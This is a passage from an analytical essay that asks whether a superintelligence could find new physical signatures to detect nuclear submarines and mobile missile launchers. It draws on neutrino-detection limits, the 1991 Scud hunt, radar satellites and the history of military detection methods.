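None of these systems has revealed a signature that physicists had not already listed. The sonar networks use machinery tones and propeller noise, and the magnetic ones use the dipole field of a hull. *2D CNN‐based multi‐feature fusion detection method for the magnetic anomaly* applies a network to a less familiar signal, the magnetism of a submarine's wake, but cites work on it going back to a 1988 article by Stefanick. Stupples, the engineer who wrote the optimistic City St George's article, suggests using the optical fibres in seabed cables to measure tiny strains from passing pressure waves, which would be a new instrument for detecting sound.

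These systems are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could find, because nobody designed them to look for new effects. Researchers chose a sensor for a known signature and trained a network to recognise labelled examples of it. Soti and colleagues mapped which frequencies their network relied on and found that it used very low ones for passenger ships and somewhat higher ones for tugs. Such maps could reveal an unexpected feature of a ship's sound, but only if the hydrophone had recorded it.

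Networks that learn only the background are more promising for this purpose, since they flag anything unusual, even if nobody predicted it. A navy could train one on years of magnetic, temperature, chemical or biological measurements. The navy would then need to know where submarines had been, because storms, whales and faulty instruments would also produce patterns new to the network.

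## Detecting naval reactors by their neutrinos

Designers can make a submarine quieter and cancel its magnetism, but they can't block the neutrinos from its reactor, which pass through the hull and seawater. This makes neutrinos the best test of what an exotic sensor could achieve. If a superintelligence could build a compact neutrino detector, a submarine could defend itself only by running its reactor at lower power or staying farther from the detector.

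### How many neutrinos a detector would register

Splitting one uranium-235 nucleus releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so a reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat splits about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ nuclei a second. The fragments of each nucleus emit about six antineutrinos, the kind of neutrino that reactors produce, so the reactor emits about 2 × 10¹⁹ a second.

The most practical way to detect an antineutrino is inverse beta decay, in which the antineutrino hits a proton and turns it into a neutron and a positron (the electron's antiparticle). The positron produces a flash of light at once, and the neutron produces another about 100 microseconds later, when a nucleus captures it. Few other events produce this pair of flashes, so looking for it removes most of the background. Only about two of the six antineutrinos from each fission have enough energy for the reaction.

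The number of events per second is

*F* × *N* × *σ* / (4π*r*²),

where *F* is the number of fissions per second, *N* the number of hydrogen nuclei in the detector, *r* the distance, and *σ* the cross-section, the effective target area that each hydrogen nucleus presents to the antineutrinos from one fission. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, uses a value of 6.1 × 10⁻⁴³ square centimetres. A thousand tonnes of water contain about 6.7 × 10³¹ hydrogen nuclei, so at 10 kilometres a 100-megawatt reactor would cause about 0.9 events a day.

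A submarine on patrol uses much less power. Hallsjö assumes that power rises with the cube of speed, so a boat that needs 100 megawatts at 20 knots would need 12.5 at 10 knots. The reactor also has to power the boat's other equipment, so the table uses 30 megawatts, the same figure as the earlier estimate of a submarine's heat. The table gives the number of events in 1,000 tonnes of water, before accounting for losses and background.

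| Distance | 100 megawatts | 30 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 87 a day | 26 a day |
| 10 km | 0.9 a day | one every 4 days |
| 100 km | one every 4 months | one every 13 months |

These rates assume that the submarine stays still. If it passes 10 kilometres away at 5 metres a second, the detector receives fewer neutrinos from the whole pass than it would from two hours with the submarine at its closest point. A detector with 1,000 tonnes of water would register 0.02 events on average, and it would take about 500,000 tonnes to register an average of ten.

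Reactors on land are easier to find because they don't move. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) describes successful demonstrations at distances from 10 metres to a kilometre, with the cooperation of the reactors' operators. *SNIF* (2010) calculated that one very large detector, more than 1,500 metres under water, could detect a secret 300-megawatt reactor 300 kilometres away after six months. In that time, a submarine moving at 5 metres a second would travel almost 80,000 kilometres. Even for reactors on land, *SNIF* foresaw "formidable obstacles", and Guillian's *Far Field Monitoring of Rogue Nuclear Activity* put the cost of monitoring one region at several billion dollars, assuming that engineers could build detectors of a million tonnes or more.

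### Straits and power stations

Submarines are easier to detect in a strait because they must pass close to the detector. Hallsjö imagines a 20,000-tonne detector in the middle of the Strait of Gibraltar, where every submarine would pass within about 3 kilometres. Over six hours, a submarine with a 100-megawatt reactor crossing at 18 knots would cause about 1.6 events, compared with 0.11 from background. If two or more events in that time count as a detection, the detector would catch 51% of crossings and give a false alarm about once every 45 days.

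At 10 knots, the chance of noticing the same submarine falls to about one in eight if reactor power varies with the cube of speed, or to nearly 40% if the reactor still produces 30 megawatts. Hallsjö estimates that matching the Gibraltar performance across the 800-kilometre gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain would take about 133 detectors, containing 2.7 million tonnes of detector liquid in total. Physicists are still interested in the idea. *Summary of the 16th Applied Antineutrino Physics Workshop 2023* (2024) mentions a talk by Alex Goldsack on SNIFR, a concept for identifying submarines by their neutrinos.

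Nuclear power stations complicate the search because they also emit neutrinos. A 3,000-megawatt power reactor 100 kilometres away causes as many events in a detector as a 30-megawatt submarine reactor 10 kilometres away. Hallsjö estimates the total background for the Gibraltar detector at about 0.44 events a day, which is probably too low. French nuclear power stations, roughly 1,500 kilometres from Gibraltar, produce about 120,000 megawatts of heat on average. By the formula above, they alone would add about half an event a day, even after about half of their neutrinos change on the way into types that inverse beta decay cannot detect. Spain's nuclear power stations, which are much closer, would add to that.

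A false alarm needs two background events in the same period, so doubling the background rate would roughly quadruple the false alarms. The operator can predict the average number of events from power stations but not when each will arrive.

### Weber's sapphire crystals

In the 1980s, Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland claimed that a crystal small enough to hold could replace these enormous tanks. He was already known for claiming to have detected gravitational waves, a result other physicists had tried and failed to reproduce. *Experimental Research on Scattering* (Weber 1979), a report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, proposed that all the atoms in a solid could scatter a single neutrino together.

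Ordinarily, *N* atoms scatter *N* times as many neutrinos as one atom does. But neutrinos also behave as waves. If the waves scattered by all the atoms stayed in step, the combined wave would be *N* times as high. The chance of scattering depends on the square of the height, so it would be *N*² times as large. A 100-gram sapphire crystal contains about 3 × 10²⁴ atoms, so the gain would be enormous.

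Weber then reported measuring the effect. According to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2017), the 1984 experiment used sapphire crystals on a torsion balance, which measures small forces by how far they twist a suspended bar. A radioactive tritium source seemed to push the crystals away, and Weber calculated a cross-section of about one square centimetre.

Weber next took a balance to a nuclear reactor. It held 100 grams of sapphire on one side and 100 grams of lead on the other. A larger sapphire crystal, which was supposed to block the neutrinos, moved in and out of the line between the balance and the reactor. Weber compared the force with the reactor on and off and reported a cross-section of 2.7 square centimetres for the 100-gram crystal. Standard theory gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ square centimetres, so the claimed effect was about 10¹⁸ times too large.

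Theorists objected that waves scattered by a whole crystal stay in step in all directions only if the wavelength is at least as large as the crystal. A typical reactor neutrino has a wavelength of about 10⁻¹² metres, less than a hundredth of the distance between neighbouring atoms, so the waves scattered by different atoms mostly cancel. If the enhancement were real, X-rays and neutrons should also have shown it in crystals, and no one had seen it.

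Other experimenters tested the claim anyway, using neutrinos from the sun, for which Weber had also reported a force. In 1992, Franson and Jacobs measured 0.3% of the force they would expect if sapphire scattered every neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.3%, while Weber's result implied 86%. In 1994, a group using silicon crystals found less than 1/530 of the force Weber's theory predicted. A 2006 experiment with sapphire also detected no force, though its noise was 526 times smaller than the predicted force.

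### What the JASON primer ruled out

The US Navy could not wait for these experiments, because if Weber was right, finding submarines from hundreds of kilometres away would be easy. It turned to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government on defence. One official brought up Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, as *Superintelligence Strategy* does today, and asked, "And are you JASON professors smarter than Rutherford?" The scientists therefore had to prove Weber's claim impossible, since calling it incredible would not be enough.

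*Neutrino Detection Primer* (Callan, Dyson and Treiman, 1987) sorts all detectors into four classes. In the table, *N* is the number of atoms in the detector and *G* is the very small constant that sets the strength of the weak force.

| Class | What it measures | Performance grows with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent radiochemical | Atoms that neutrinos have turned into another element | *NG*² | Works, but slowly |
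| Incoherent physical | Individual neutrino hits as they happen | *NG*² | Works, but modestly |
| Coherent linear | A steady twist or magnetic effect from the stream of neutrinos | *NG* | Signal far too small |
| Coherent quadratic | Neutrinos that many atoms scatter in step | *N*ᵖ*G*², with *p* up to 2 | Real sources are too spread out |

The linear detectors looked promising because they avoid one factor of *G*. Passing neutrinos exert a tiny twist on the spins of electrons in a magnetised material. The defence company Raytheon proposed detecting the resulting magnetism with a SQUID, the superconducting sensor described earlier. Callan and colleagues calculated that, ten metres from a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the signal would take about 10²⁴ seconds to emerge from the SQUID's noise, or about two million times the age of the universe.

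Measuring the twist mechanically looked better, but the signal was still ten million times smaller than the noise. A 100-megawatt submarine 10 kilometres away would provide ten million times fewer neutrinos than that reactor, so its signal would be about 10¹⁴ times smaller than the noise. No law of physics forbids a linear detector, so better instruments would narrow this gap, but they would have to improve enormously to close it.

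The quadratic detectors, including Weber's, fail even with perfect instruments. A flawless crystal can scatter neutrinos *N*² times as strongly as one atom, but only into a few narrow beams. The solid angle of each beam shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−2/3), which reduces the total gain from *N*² to *N*^(4/3). The crystal also scatters only neutrinos within a narrow energy range, whose width shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/3). This reduces the gain to *N*, the same as for a loose pile of atoms. For 10²⁴ atoms, the range is about a ten-thousandth of an electronvolt wide, while reactor neutrinos are spread over several million electronvolts.

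The energy condition doesn't apply to neutrinos that continue straight ahead, but these don't help with detection because they transfer no momentum to the crystal and leave it unchanged.

Callan and colleagues then proved theorems that cover any detector, crystal or not. The theorems bound the rate at which neutrinos can transfer energy or momentum, averaged over the neutrinos' energies or directions. That rate can't be much more than *N* times the rate for a single atom. The proofs rest on four assumptions:

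- The weak force acts at a point, and each neutrino scatters at most once.
- The detector has a finite density.
- The detector starts in its lowest energy state.
- The neutrinos are spread out in energy or in direction.

The last condition holds for a submarine, whose neutrinos arrive nearly parallel at a distant detector but have a wide range of energies because of the decays in the reactor. The proofs also show that two particles can reinforce each other's scattering only if they are within about a wavelength of each other. For reactor neutrinos, this excludes neighbouring atoms but not the particles inside a single nucleus.

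### Scattering off whole nuclei

A nucleus is about a hundred times smaller than the wavelength of a typical reactor neutrino, so all its neutrons scatter the neutrino in step, and the cross-section grows with the square of the number of neutrons. This reaction, coherent elastic neutrino-nucleus scattering, is the most likely one a detector can use. But the nucleus recoils with at most a few hundred electronvolts of energy, so for a long time nobody could detect the reaction at a reactor.

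Pimpale's hope for a compact detector rests partly on an experiment that detected reactor neutrinos scattering in only 3 kilograms of material. Pimpale thinks a mature version of the technique could improve on current detectors by a factor of 10,000, but known cross-sections don't support that. By the primer's formula, a tonne of germanium would scatter about 17 times as many reactor neutrinos as a tonne of water registers by inverse beta decay. A tonne of uranium, the best case, would scatter about 65 times as many. A real detector would gain less, because it would miss the weakest recoils.

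The CONUS+ detector could be as small as 3 kilograms because it was about 21 metres from the core of a 3,600-megawatt power reactor in Switzerland. It registered about 400 neutrinos in 119 days. About 28 million times fewer neutrinos would reach it from a 30-megawatt submarine reactor 10 kilometres away. To record one event a day from that submarine, the same technology would need about 25,000 tonnes of germanium, more than a century of world production. A detector using inverse beta decay would need about 4,000 tonnes of water.

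These recoils also lack the second flash that identifies inverse beta decay, so background is harder to reject. Callan and colleagues called it "utterly unrealistic" to imagine a highly sensitive neutrino detector working on a ship or submarine, where it has little shielding from cosmic rays.

They had already worked out how well a perfect detector of this kind could search. Its search rate in square kilometres a day would be

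*PW* / (*k* − 1),

where *P* is the submarine's reactor power in megawatts, *W* the detector's mass in tonnes and *k* the number of neutrinos needed to claim a detection. With 100 megawatts, 100 tonnes and only two neutrinos, this gives 10,000 square kilometres a day, about as good as sonar in favourable conditions. But the primer assumes about 2.5 times as many neutrinos per megawatt as the calculation above. With that corrected and the power reduced to 30 megawatts, the rate is about 1,100 square kilometres a day. Covering 20 million square miles daily would take about 47,000 perfect detectors, each with 100 tonnes of the best possible material and no background at all.

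### Superradiance and the assumption that fails

Pimpale's more ambitious hope is that quantum effects could make neutrino detectors "tens of orders of magnitudes smaller". Pimpale calls this speculative. Exceeding the primer's limit by that much would require atoms to act together and at least one of the assumptions behind it to fail.

In superradiance, many atoms emit or absorb radiation collectively, at a rate that grows with the square of their number. Physicists have known since the 1950s that this happens with light. In *Superradiant Neutrino Lasers from Radioactive Condensates*, Jones and Formaggio (2024) proposed using it to make neutrinos. They would cool radioactive rubidium until its atoms all shared one quantum state. The atoms would then decay together, more than 1,000 times faster than usual.

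Lu, Lin and Ketterle replied in 2026 that the scheme cannot work. Neutrinos are fermions, a class of particles for which the contributions of different atoms cancel. DeVoe (2026) gives a simpler objection in *Comment on "Fundamental Impossibility of a Superradiant Neutrino Laser"*. Atoms that start out independent synchronise by repeatedly absorbing and re-emitting what their neighbours emit. A neutrino would travel at least 10²⁰ centimetres through matter, about 100 light years, before interacting, so the atoms would never influence one another.

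Even a working neutrino laser would do little to help find submarines. It might produce the neutrinos of nearly one energy that a quadratic detector needs, but a submarine hunter cannot control what the submarine's reactor emits.

Another proposal, which is harder to dismiss, uses a different detector. *Superradiant Interactions of the Cosmic Neutrino Background, Axions, Dark Matter* (Arvanitaki, Dimopoulos and Galanis, 2024) describes a sample of atomic nuclei or electrons in a magnetic field. Each has a spin that can point along the field or against it, and the two states differ slightly in energy. If every spin starts in an equal mixture of the two states, passing neutrinos can flip spins at a rate that grows with the square of the number of spins. The rate cannot grow this way if all the spins start in the lower state.

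The primer's assumption that the detector starts in its lowest energy state is the one that fails. Callan and colleagues adopted it for convenience and thought they could remove it with some extra mathematics. They were thinking of the slight warmth of any real detector and did not consider one deliberately prepared in a mixture of states. DeVoe's objection does not apply either, because physicists can put the spins in step beforehand without neutrinos.

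Arvanitaki and colleagues calculate that neutrinos left over from the Big Bang would flip spins in a 10-centimetre sphere about once a second, some 10²¹ times the ordinary rate. This is the kind of gain Pimpale hopes for. However, those neutrinos have very little energy and wavelengths of about 2 millimetres. For a sphere of radius *R* much larger than the wavelength *λ*, the gain is about

*N* / (2π*R*/*λ*)²,

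because the spins stay in step only for neutrinos that continue almost straight ahead. With a wavelength of 2.1 millimetres, this reproduces the factor of 10²¹. With the wavelength of a typical reactor neutrino, it gives about 200.

A gain of 200 would still be valuable if the operator could count the flips, but that is extremely difficult. Neutrinos flip spins up and down at nearly the same rate, so they barely change the total energy and otherwise only add a little noise. In the simplest mixed state, the number of upper-state spins in the sphere is already uncertain by about 5 × 10¹². By a rough estimate, a 30-megawatt submarine 10 kilometres away would flip one spin in the sphere per century.

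The flip rate grows with the fourth power of the radius, so a sphere 1.3 metres in radius might reach one flip a day. The operator would have to keep about 3 × 10²⁹ spins in step and detect a single flip among them. An entangled state, in which the spins share a single quantum description, could in principle have an exactly known number in the upper state, but nobody has made one at close to that scale. *Superradiant Interactions for Relic Detection with Entangled Nuclear Spins* (2025) describes a long-term programme to develop such detectors with the methods of nuclear magnetic resonance, with the goal of detecting neutrinos from the Big Bang.

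A superintelligence might find a much better way to read out the spins, which would be a valuable new instrument. But it could not get the 10²¹-fold gain for submarines, because that gain depends on the neutrinos' wavelength, which the decays in the submarine's reactor determine.

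## Mobile missile launchers and the 1991 Scud hunt

The signals from a mobile missile launcher are easy to detect, unlike a submarine's neutrinos, but a roof, a hill or a cloud can block most of them. A Russian launcher for intercontinental missiles has 16 wheels, is more than 20 metres long and weighs about 120 tonnes when loaded. It would be more than 40 pixels long in a commercial satellite photograph with a resolution of half a metre.

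Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations in peacetime and would send them out in a crisis. An adversary would have to search for them only after they left.

### What a launcher gives off

| Signature | Sensor | What blocks or confuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and size | Camera | Night, cloud, roofs, similar vehicles |
| Radar reflection | Imaging radar | Metal netting, steep valleys, similar vehicles |
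| Movement | Moving-target radar | Stopping |
| Engine heat | Infrared camera | Cloud, roofs, any other hot engine |
| Exhaust gas | Laser tuned to the gas | Cloud, sealed tunnels, other trucks |
| Ground vibration | Buried sensor near the road | Distance, heavy trucks |
| Tyre tracks | Repeated radar images | Paved roads, rain |
| Radio traffic | Listening satellite | Land lines, very short messages, decoy transmitters |
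| Launch flash | Infrared satellite | Almost nothing, but the missile has gone |

Cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that these conditions occur together over land about 30% of the time. They also checked the 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite camera could have photographed all four at once in only 64 hours of the year.

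Radar works at night and through cloud. An imaging radar combines the echoes it collects along its path into a picture as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. A moving-target radar looks for echoes whose frequency the target's motion has shifted, so it cannot detect a parked launcher. Detecting the shift from orbit is difficult because the satellite, moving at about 7.5 kilometres a second, shifts the frequency more than 600 times as much as a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has nonetheless detected cars moving at only 8 kilometres an hour.

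The launch flash is the only signal a missile crew cannot hide. Detecting it helps an attacker hunt launchers that must reload and fire again, as Iraq's did in 1991, but it comes too late against nuclear launchers, which the attacker wants to destroy before they fire.

### The hunt in Iraq

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, ballistic missiles with a range of a few hundred kilometres, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The US Air Force later sponsored an independent study of the air campaign, the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which includes *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993). Its researchers had no access to Iraqi records, so they knew much more about what pilots did than about what they hit. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, an essay by the pseudonymous secretaryrofdefenserock, brings together the Survey's findings on the Scuds and those of later studies.

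Iraq had roughly 36 mobile launchers and launched 88 Scuds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* reports that allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets. That fits the essay's count of about 1,500 strikes on anything connected with the missiles, including bunkers and fixed launch sites, and 1,000 patrols sent to find mobile launchers that attacked other targets instead.

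Pilots detected Scud launches fairly well in 1991, but tracking failed within minutes. They saw a launch on 42 occasions and kept enough contact with the launch site to use their weapons on only eight. If they had seen all 88 launches and followed them up no better, they would have attacked about 17 times. After the war, the US Defense Intelligence Agency could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

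During the war, *Time* reported that American commanders had announced the destruction of 16 mobile launchers, while Iraq insisted it had lost none. Aircrews and special forces eventually reported destroying about 100, nearly three times as many as Iraq probably owned. Almost all of these seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles with a similar heat signature. UN inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launcher, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. A few destroyed launchers may have gone unnoticed, but the total was probably very small.

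The Scud hunt failed partly because aircrews had trouble detecting launchers. In a flight test before the war, crews in the types of aircraft later used for the hunt found a launcher less than half the time, even with its exact coordinates. Finding it was almost impossible when the missile was not upright. During the war, the region had one of its longest spells of bad weather in recent history, and Iraqi crews routinely fired from under low cloud.

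Other failures had little to do with sensors. American analysts had worked out before the war that Iraqi crews moved mainly at night, hid in buildings and earth-covered trenches, and fired near sunset or sunrise. They also knew that Iraq had surveyed launch points in the western desert. But commanders considered the Scud militarily unimportant and made no plan to hunt mobile launchers. The coalition destroyed or neutralised 64 fixed launch positions in western Iraq, but Iraq never tried to fire from them. The Defense Intelligence Agency admitted afterwards that it had not known how many mobile launchers there were, so even an accurate count of kills could not have shown whether any remained.

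The hunt did disrupt the launches. Iraq fired 49 missiles in the first ten days and 39 in the remaining thirty. The Survey attributes the drop to attacks on supply routes and the danger to crews, since the launchers themselves survived. The launch rate rose again in the last two weeks. Slowing the launches was useful in a conventional war, but it would do little to protect a country that had started a nuclear one.

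Colonel Mark Kipphut compared the Scud hunt with the Allied campaign against German V-weapons in the Second World War and found much the same pattern. Allied bombers wrecked the large launch sites in France, and the Germans switched to small, camouflaged ones. They still launched more than 80 weapons a day in the summer of 1944.

### How quickly the search area grows

The Pentagon estimated that a Scud launcher could be five miles from its launch site within ten minutes, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. An aircraft arriving then might have to search 78 square miles. For a launcher that drives at speed *v* for a time *t* in an unknown direction, the area is

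π*v*²*t*².

The launcher, driving at 40 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes, could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its starting point, a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. After an hour the circle covers about 5,000 square kilometres. That is 16 times the area the submarine in the earlier example could reach in the same time at 10 kilometres an hour. However, a radar satellite can search land much faster than a ship can search the sea.

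The circle is smaller if the launcher has to stay on roads. If the distance by road averages 1.3 times the straight-line distance, the launcher gets only about 15 kilometres away in half an hour, and the circle covers about 750 square kilometres. With 100 metres of suitable road per square kilometre, the searcher has about 75 kilometres of road to check. If there is only one road, with no junctions, the launcher is somewhere on a 40-kilometre stretch, and the length to search grows in proportion to time instead of the square of time.

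The circle starts growing again from zero each time a sensor detects the launcher, so the time between observations matters more than how sharp each one is. Pimpale estimates that radar satellites currently pass over a given region about 30 minutes apart, the same delay as in this example.

### Radar satellites and image recognition since 1991

In 1991 the US military's moving-target radar flew on aircraft, which cannot cross another country's territory in peacetime. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of how satellites might detect moving targets instead. The most capable design in the study had 21 satellites and would have cost $66–95 billion to build and operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area only 20–40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, and each extra satellite would have cost about $1 billion.

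Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram ones for $5–10 million each, and their best images have a resolution of 25 centimetres. But each covers only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as one of the large satellites in the 2007 study. Matching one large satellite's coverage would take about 100 small ones, costing $500 million to $1 billion in total, so the cost of covering a given area has fallen much less than the price of a satellite. The bigger change is that 100 satellites pass overhead far more often than one, which shortens the gaps in coverage.

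Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. The United States plans to start launching satellites that detect moving targets in 2028, according to Pimpale, and FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes sharply rising investment by the United States, China and Russia. American forces also worry about their own launchers, and *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) treats the survival of Army and Marine Corps missile launchers near China as an open question.

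The satellites' owner would also have to tell each launcher apart from other traffic after every gap. Suppose a program picks out the right vehicle 99% of the time. A day has 48 half-hour gaps, so the chance of following one launcher for a whole day is

0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.62.

To have a 95% chance of following all 198 of Russia's road-mobile intercontinental launchers for a day, the program could make only about one mistake in 185,000 attempts, assuming mistakes are independent. This figure somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the searcher can look again for a launcher it has lost. Shorter gaps between observations also make each match easier, since fewer vehicles could have reached the new position.

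Better image recognition would reduce the mistakes, but only if launchers differ from other objects in the images. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the Soviet Union had a programme in the 1980s to put an intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked like a common semi-trailer truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. If a country had 300,000 such trucks, software that mistook one in a thousand for a launcher would produce 300 false alarms. Fetter and Sankaran add that a country may keep its best countermeasures out of peacetime exercises, so the software might first be tested against them in a war.

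The recent war with Iran gives some idea of how launchers fare against newer sensors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May on a CIA analysis that Iran still had about 75% of its prewar mobile launchers after weeks of American and Israeli bombing. Five days later, it reported assessments that put the figure at about 70%. Yet the US defence secretary had said that Iran's missile and drone attacks were down by 90%, according to a CNN report relayed by Kurdistan24. As in 1991, the attackers seem to have cut the rate of fire much more than the number of launchers.

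The Iranian figures are weak evidence about satellites, though. Iran kept many launchers in tunnels and caves, where rock protected them even if the attackers knew their location. Secretaryrofdefenserock also points out that outsiders do not know how much of the bombing was aimed at launchers.

### Hiding between satellite passes

Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks most of the debate underestimates launcher crews, because earlier scholars implicitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly. His talk *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023) presented a qualitative model in which several kinds of sensor, including radar satellites, work together to follow a launcher. He argued that sensible crews can make their launchers survivable today with simple changes in operation, and that technical countermeasures could keep them survivable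 into the near future as sensors improve.

Pimpale summarises several of these countermeasures from MacDonald's 2025 article *Tracking mobile missiles*. The cheapest is for crews to wait under cover during each satellite pass and drive when nothing is overhead, which is possible because satellites follow predictable orbits. At 40 kilometres an hour, a 30-minute gap between passes lets a launcher reach cover 20 kilometres away, so a 300-kilometre route would need 15 shelters. It would need 90 with five-minute gaps and 450 with one-minute gaps. The searcher can cheaply shorten the apparent gaps by launching dummy satellites, since the crews would have to hide from those too.

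At some point it becomes simpler to cover the road itself. Metal netting blocks radar if its holes are much smaller than the radar's wavelength, which is how the mesh in a microwave oven's door keeps the microwaves in. Many imaging satellites use a wavelength of about three centimetres, so holes a few millimetres wide would be small enough. Cameras can see through the mesh, so it also needs a layer of opaque fabric. Armies in Ukraine have tried mesh tunnels as protection against drones, and Pimpale thinks a nuclear state could put up similar ones within months. The tunnels would probably go on remote government roads, because the mesh also blocks phone and satellite-navigation signals.

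Mountains also help hide launchers, because imaging radar points sideways and a steep valley can lie in its shadow. Satellites passing at other angles can reduce this shadowing. Jamming is less attractive because a jammer gives away its own position. Decoys work against every sensor that the real launcher might trigger, but convincing ones need vehicles and crews, which the defender has to pay for.

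Pimpale is more pessimistic than MacDonald about the outcome. A laser satellite might detect exhaust gas seeping through the mesh, and the defender would then need sealed tunnels or electric vehicles. The result would resemble the expensive shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned. Individual launchers might survive, but their owner would no longer have a cheap force that can use ordinary roads. Pimpale also thinks satellites could find nearly all the launchers of an alerted country that had not finished its tunnels.

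Much of this disagreement depends on the length of the gaps between satellite passes. If satellites pass every half-hour, crews can time their moves between existing bridges and sheds, and MacDonald's argument is much stronger. Under continuous coverage, timing doesn't help, and Pimpale's worry about unfinished tunnels becomes serious. An attacker with a large arsenal can also partly make up for imprecise knowledge of where a launcher is. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American space radar could follow China's DF-31 launchers persistently, but concluded that their survival was not guaranteed against so many American weapons.

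### What an unforeseen signature would add

A new signature would be most useful if it passed through a roof and distinguished a launcher from an ordinary truck. The clearest difference is the nuclear warhead, whose plutonium emits neutrons. A warhead with four kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium emits roughly 400,000 neutrons a second. At 25 metres, about 50 cross each square metre every second, which is close to the natural background from cosmic rays. At 100 metres the figure is about three. Too few would reach a satellite to be useful, because the column of air above the launcher has as much mass as a column of water ten metres high. A decoy could also carry a small neutron source.

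The launcher's gravity is no more promising. At a distance of 400 kilometres, a 120-tonne launcher produces a pull of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres per second squared, about 200 million times weaker than a good portable gravimeter can detect. The launcher has no reactor, so it emits almost no neutrinos. Physicists have no more reason to expect an undiscovered force or particle to reveal launchers than to reveal submarines.

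An unnoticed effect of known physics is harder to rule out. A very heavy vehicle bends the road, shakes the ground and stirs the air in ways that nobody has studied from orbit. But such an effect would probably depend on the vehicle's weight, size or engine power, and the Soviet truck was meant to match ordinary traffic in weight and appearance.

There is much more room for new ways to infer where launchers are. Missile units need fuel, repairs, guards and orders, and these leave patterns in radar images and radio traffic. Pimpale adds that civilian dashcams might record a launcher on a public road. A superintelligence could combine such clues far better than human analysts can. However, American analysts knew a good deal about Iraqi habits before the 1991 war and could not use that knowledge to find the launchers. Crews can also change their habits.

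New physics therefore matters less for finding launchers than for finding submarines. Seawater and natural noise hide submarines, so a detectable signal that got past both would make them far more vulnerable. Launchers hide under cover, among traffic and in gaps in surveillance, and ordinary radar already threatens a force that neglects these protections. A government that relies on mobile launchers has more reason to worry about how many radar satellites its rivals can afford than about undiscovered physics.

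## How often known physics has produced decisive new ways of detection

Physicists can put limits on the signals they know about, but those limits are weaker evidence about an effect that nobody has noticed. History is a separate source of evidence, since scientists have found new ways to expose hidden military forces before. We can count how often they did so and how many of those cases required new physics.

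The list below includes a physical method if armed forces used it to find something that a rival had been able to hide, and the rival then had to change how it hid things. Without a rule like this, the list would consist mostly of famous successes.

| Method | When scientists knew the effect | In service | Kind of discovery | How long the advantage lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo-ranging sonar | 1880 | Early 1920s | New instrument | Until 1940, when German submarines began attacking on the surface at night |
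| Radar | 1888 | 1938 | New instrument | About 45 years against aircraft, until the first stealth aircraft |
| Cavity magnetron | 1888 | 1941 on ships, 1943 on aircraft | New instrument | Until late 1943, when German submarines got receivers for it |
| Airborne magnetic detection | Centuries ago | About 1943 | New instrument | Still in use at short range |
| Deep sound channel and SOSUS | 1944 | 1950s | New effect, with new inference | About 30 years |
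| Reconnaissance satellites | Nineteenth century | 1960 | New instrument | Still effective against anything that stays put |

Other methods would also pass the test, for example locating guns by their sound in the First World War and submarines by their radio transmissions in the Second. Both used new instruments to detect effects that physicists already understood, so adding them would not change the pattern.

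### Old effects and new instruments

Engineers often took decades to turn a known effect into a military device. Heinrich Hertz showed in 1888 that metal reflects radio waves. In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer used this to detect ships, but no navy bought his device. Britain built its chain of radar stations only after a trial in 1935, when it had better transmitters and receivers and feared German bombers.

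Sonar came about 40 years after the discovery it relies on. In 1880 Pierre and Jacques Curie found that squeezing a quartz crystal produces a voltage. Applying a voltage also makes the crystal change shape, so it can both send a pulse of sound and register its echo. Paul Langevin picked up echoes from a submarine this way in 1918, too late for the First World War.

The cavity magnetron, which John Randall and Harry Boot built in Birmingham in 1940, reached the front much faster. It produced strong radio waves about 10 centimetres long. The width of a radar beam is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a one-metre dish on an aircraft could form a beam about 6 degrees wide. The same dish could not have formed a useful beam at the 1.5-metre wavelength of earlier airborne radar. German submarines also carried receivers that detected the older radar but not the new wavelength.

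Sailors had known for centuries that iron disturbs a compass. In early 1944, American flying boats patrolling the Strait of Gibraltar with magnetic detectors began to find German submarines that had been slipping through submerged. The method worked because the submarines had to pass through a narrow strip of water. It has never been much use for searching open sea, and a naval training text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes its range as too short for an initial search.

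Satellites made nuclear forces on land easier to find, but no one has developed a comparable way to detect them at sea. *Fluid Foundations* (Mendenhall, 2018), a history of ocean concealment, lists the surveillance aircraft and satellites of the early Cold War as one reason the United States moved so much of its deterrent under water.

### The deep sound channel and SOSUS

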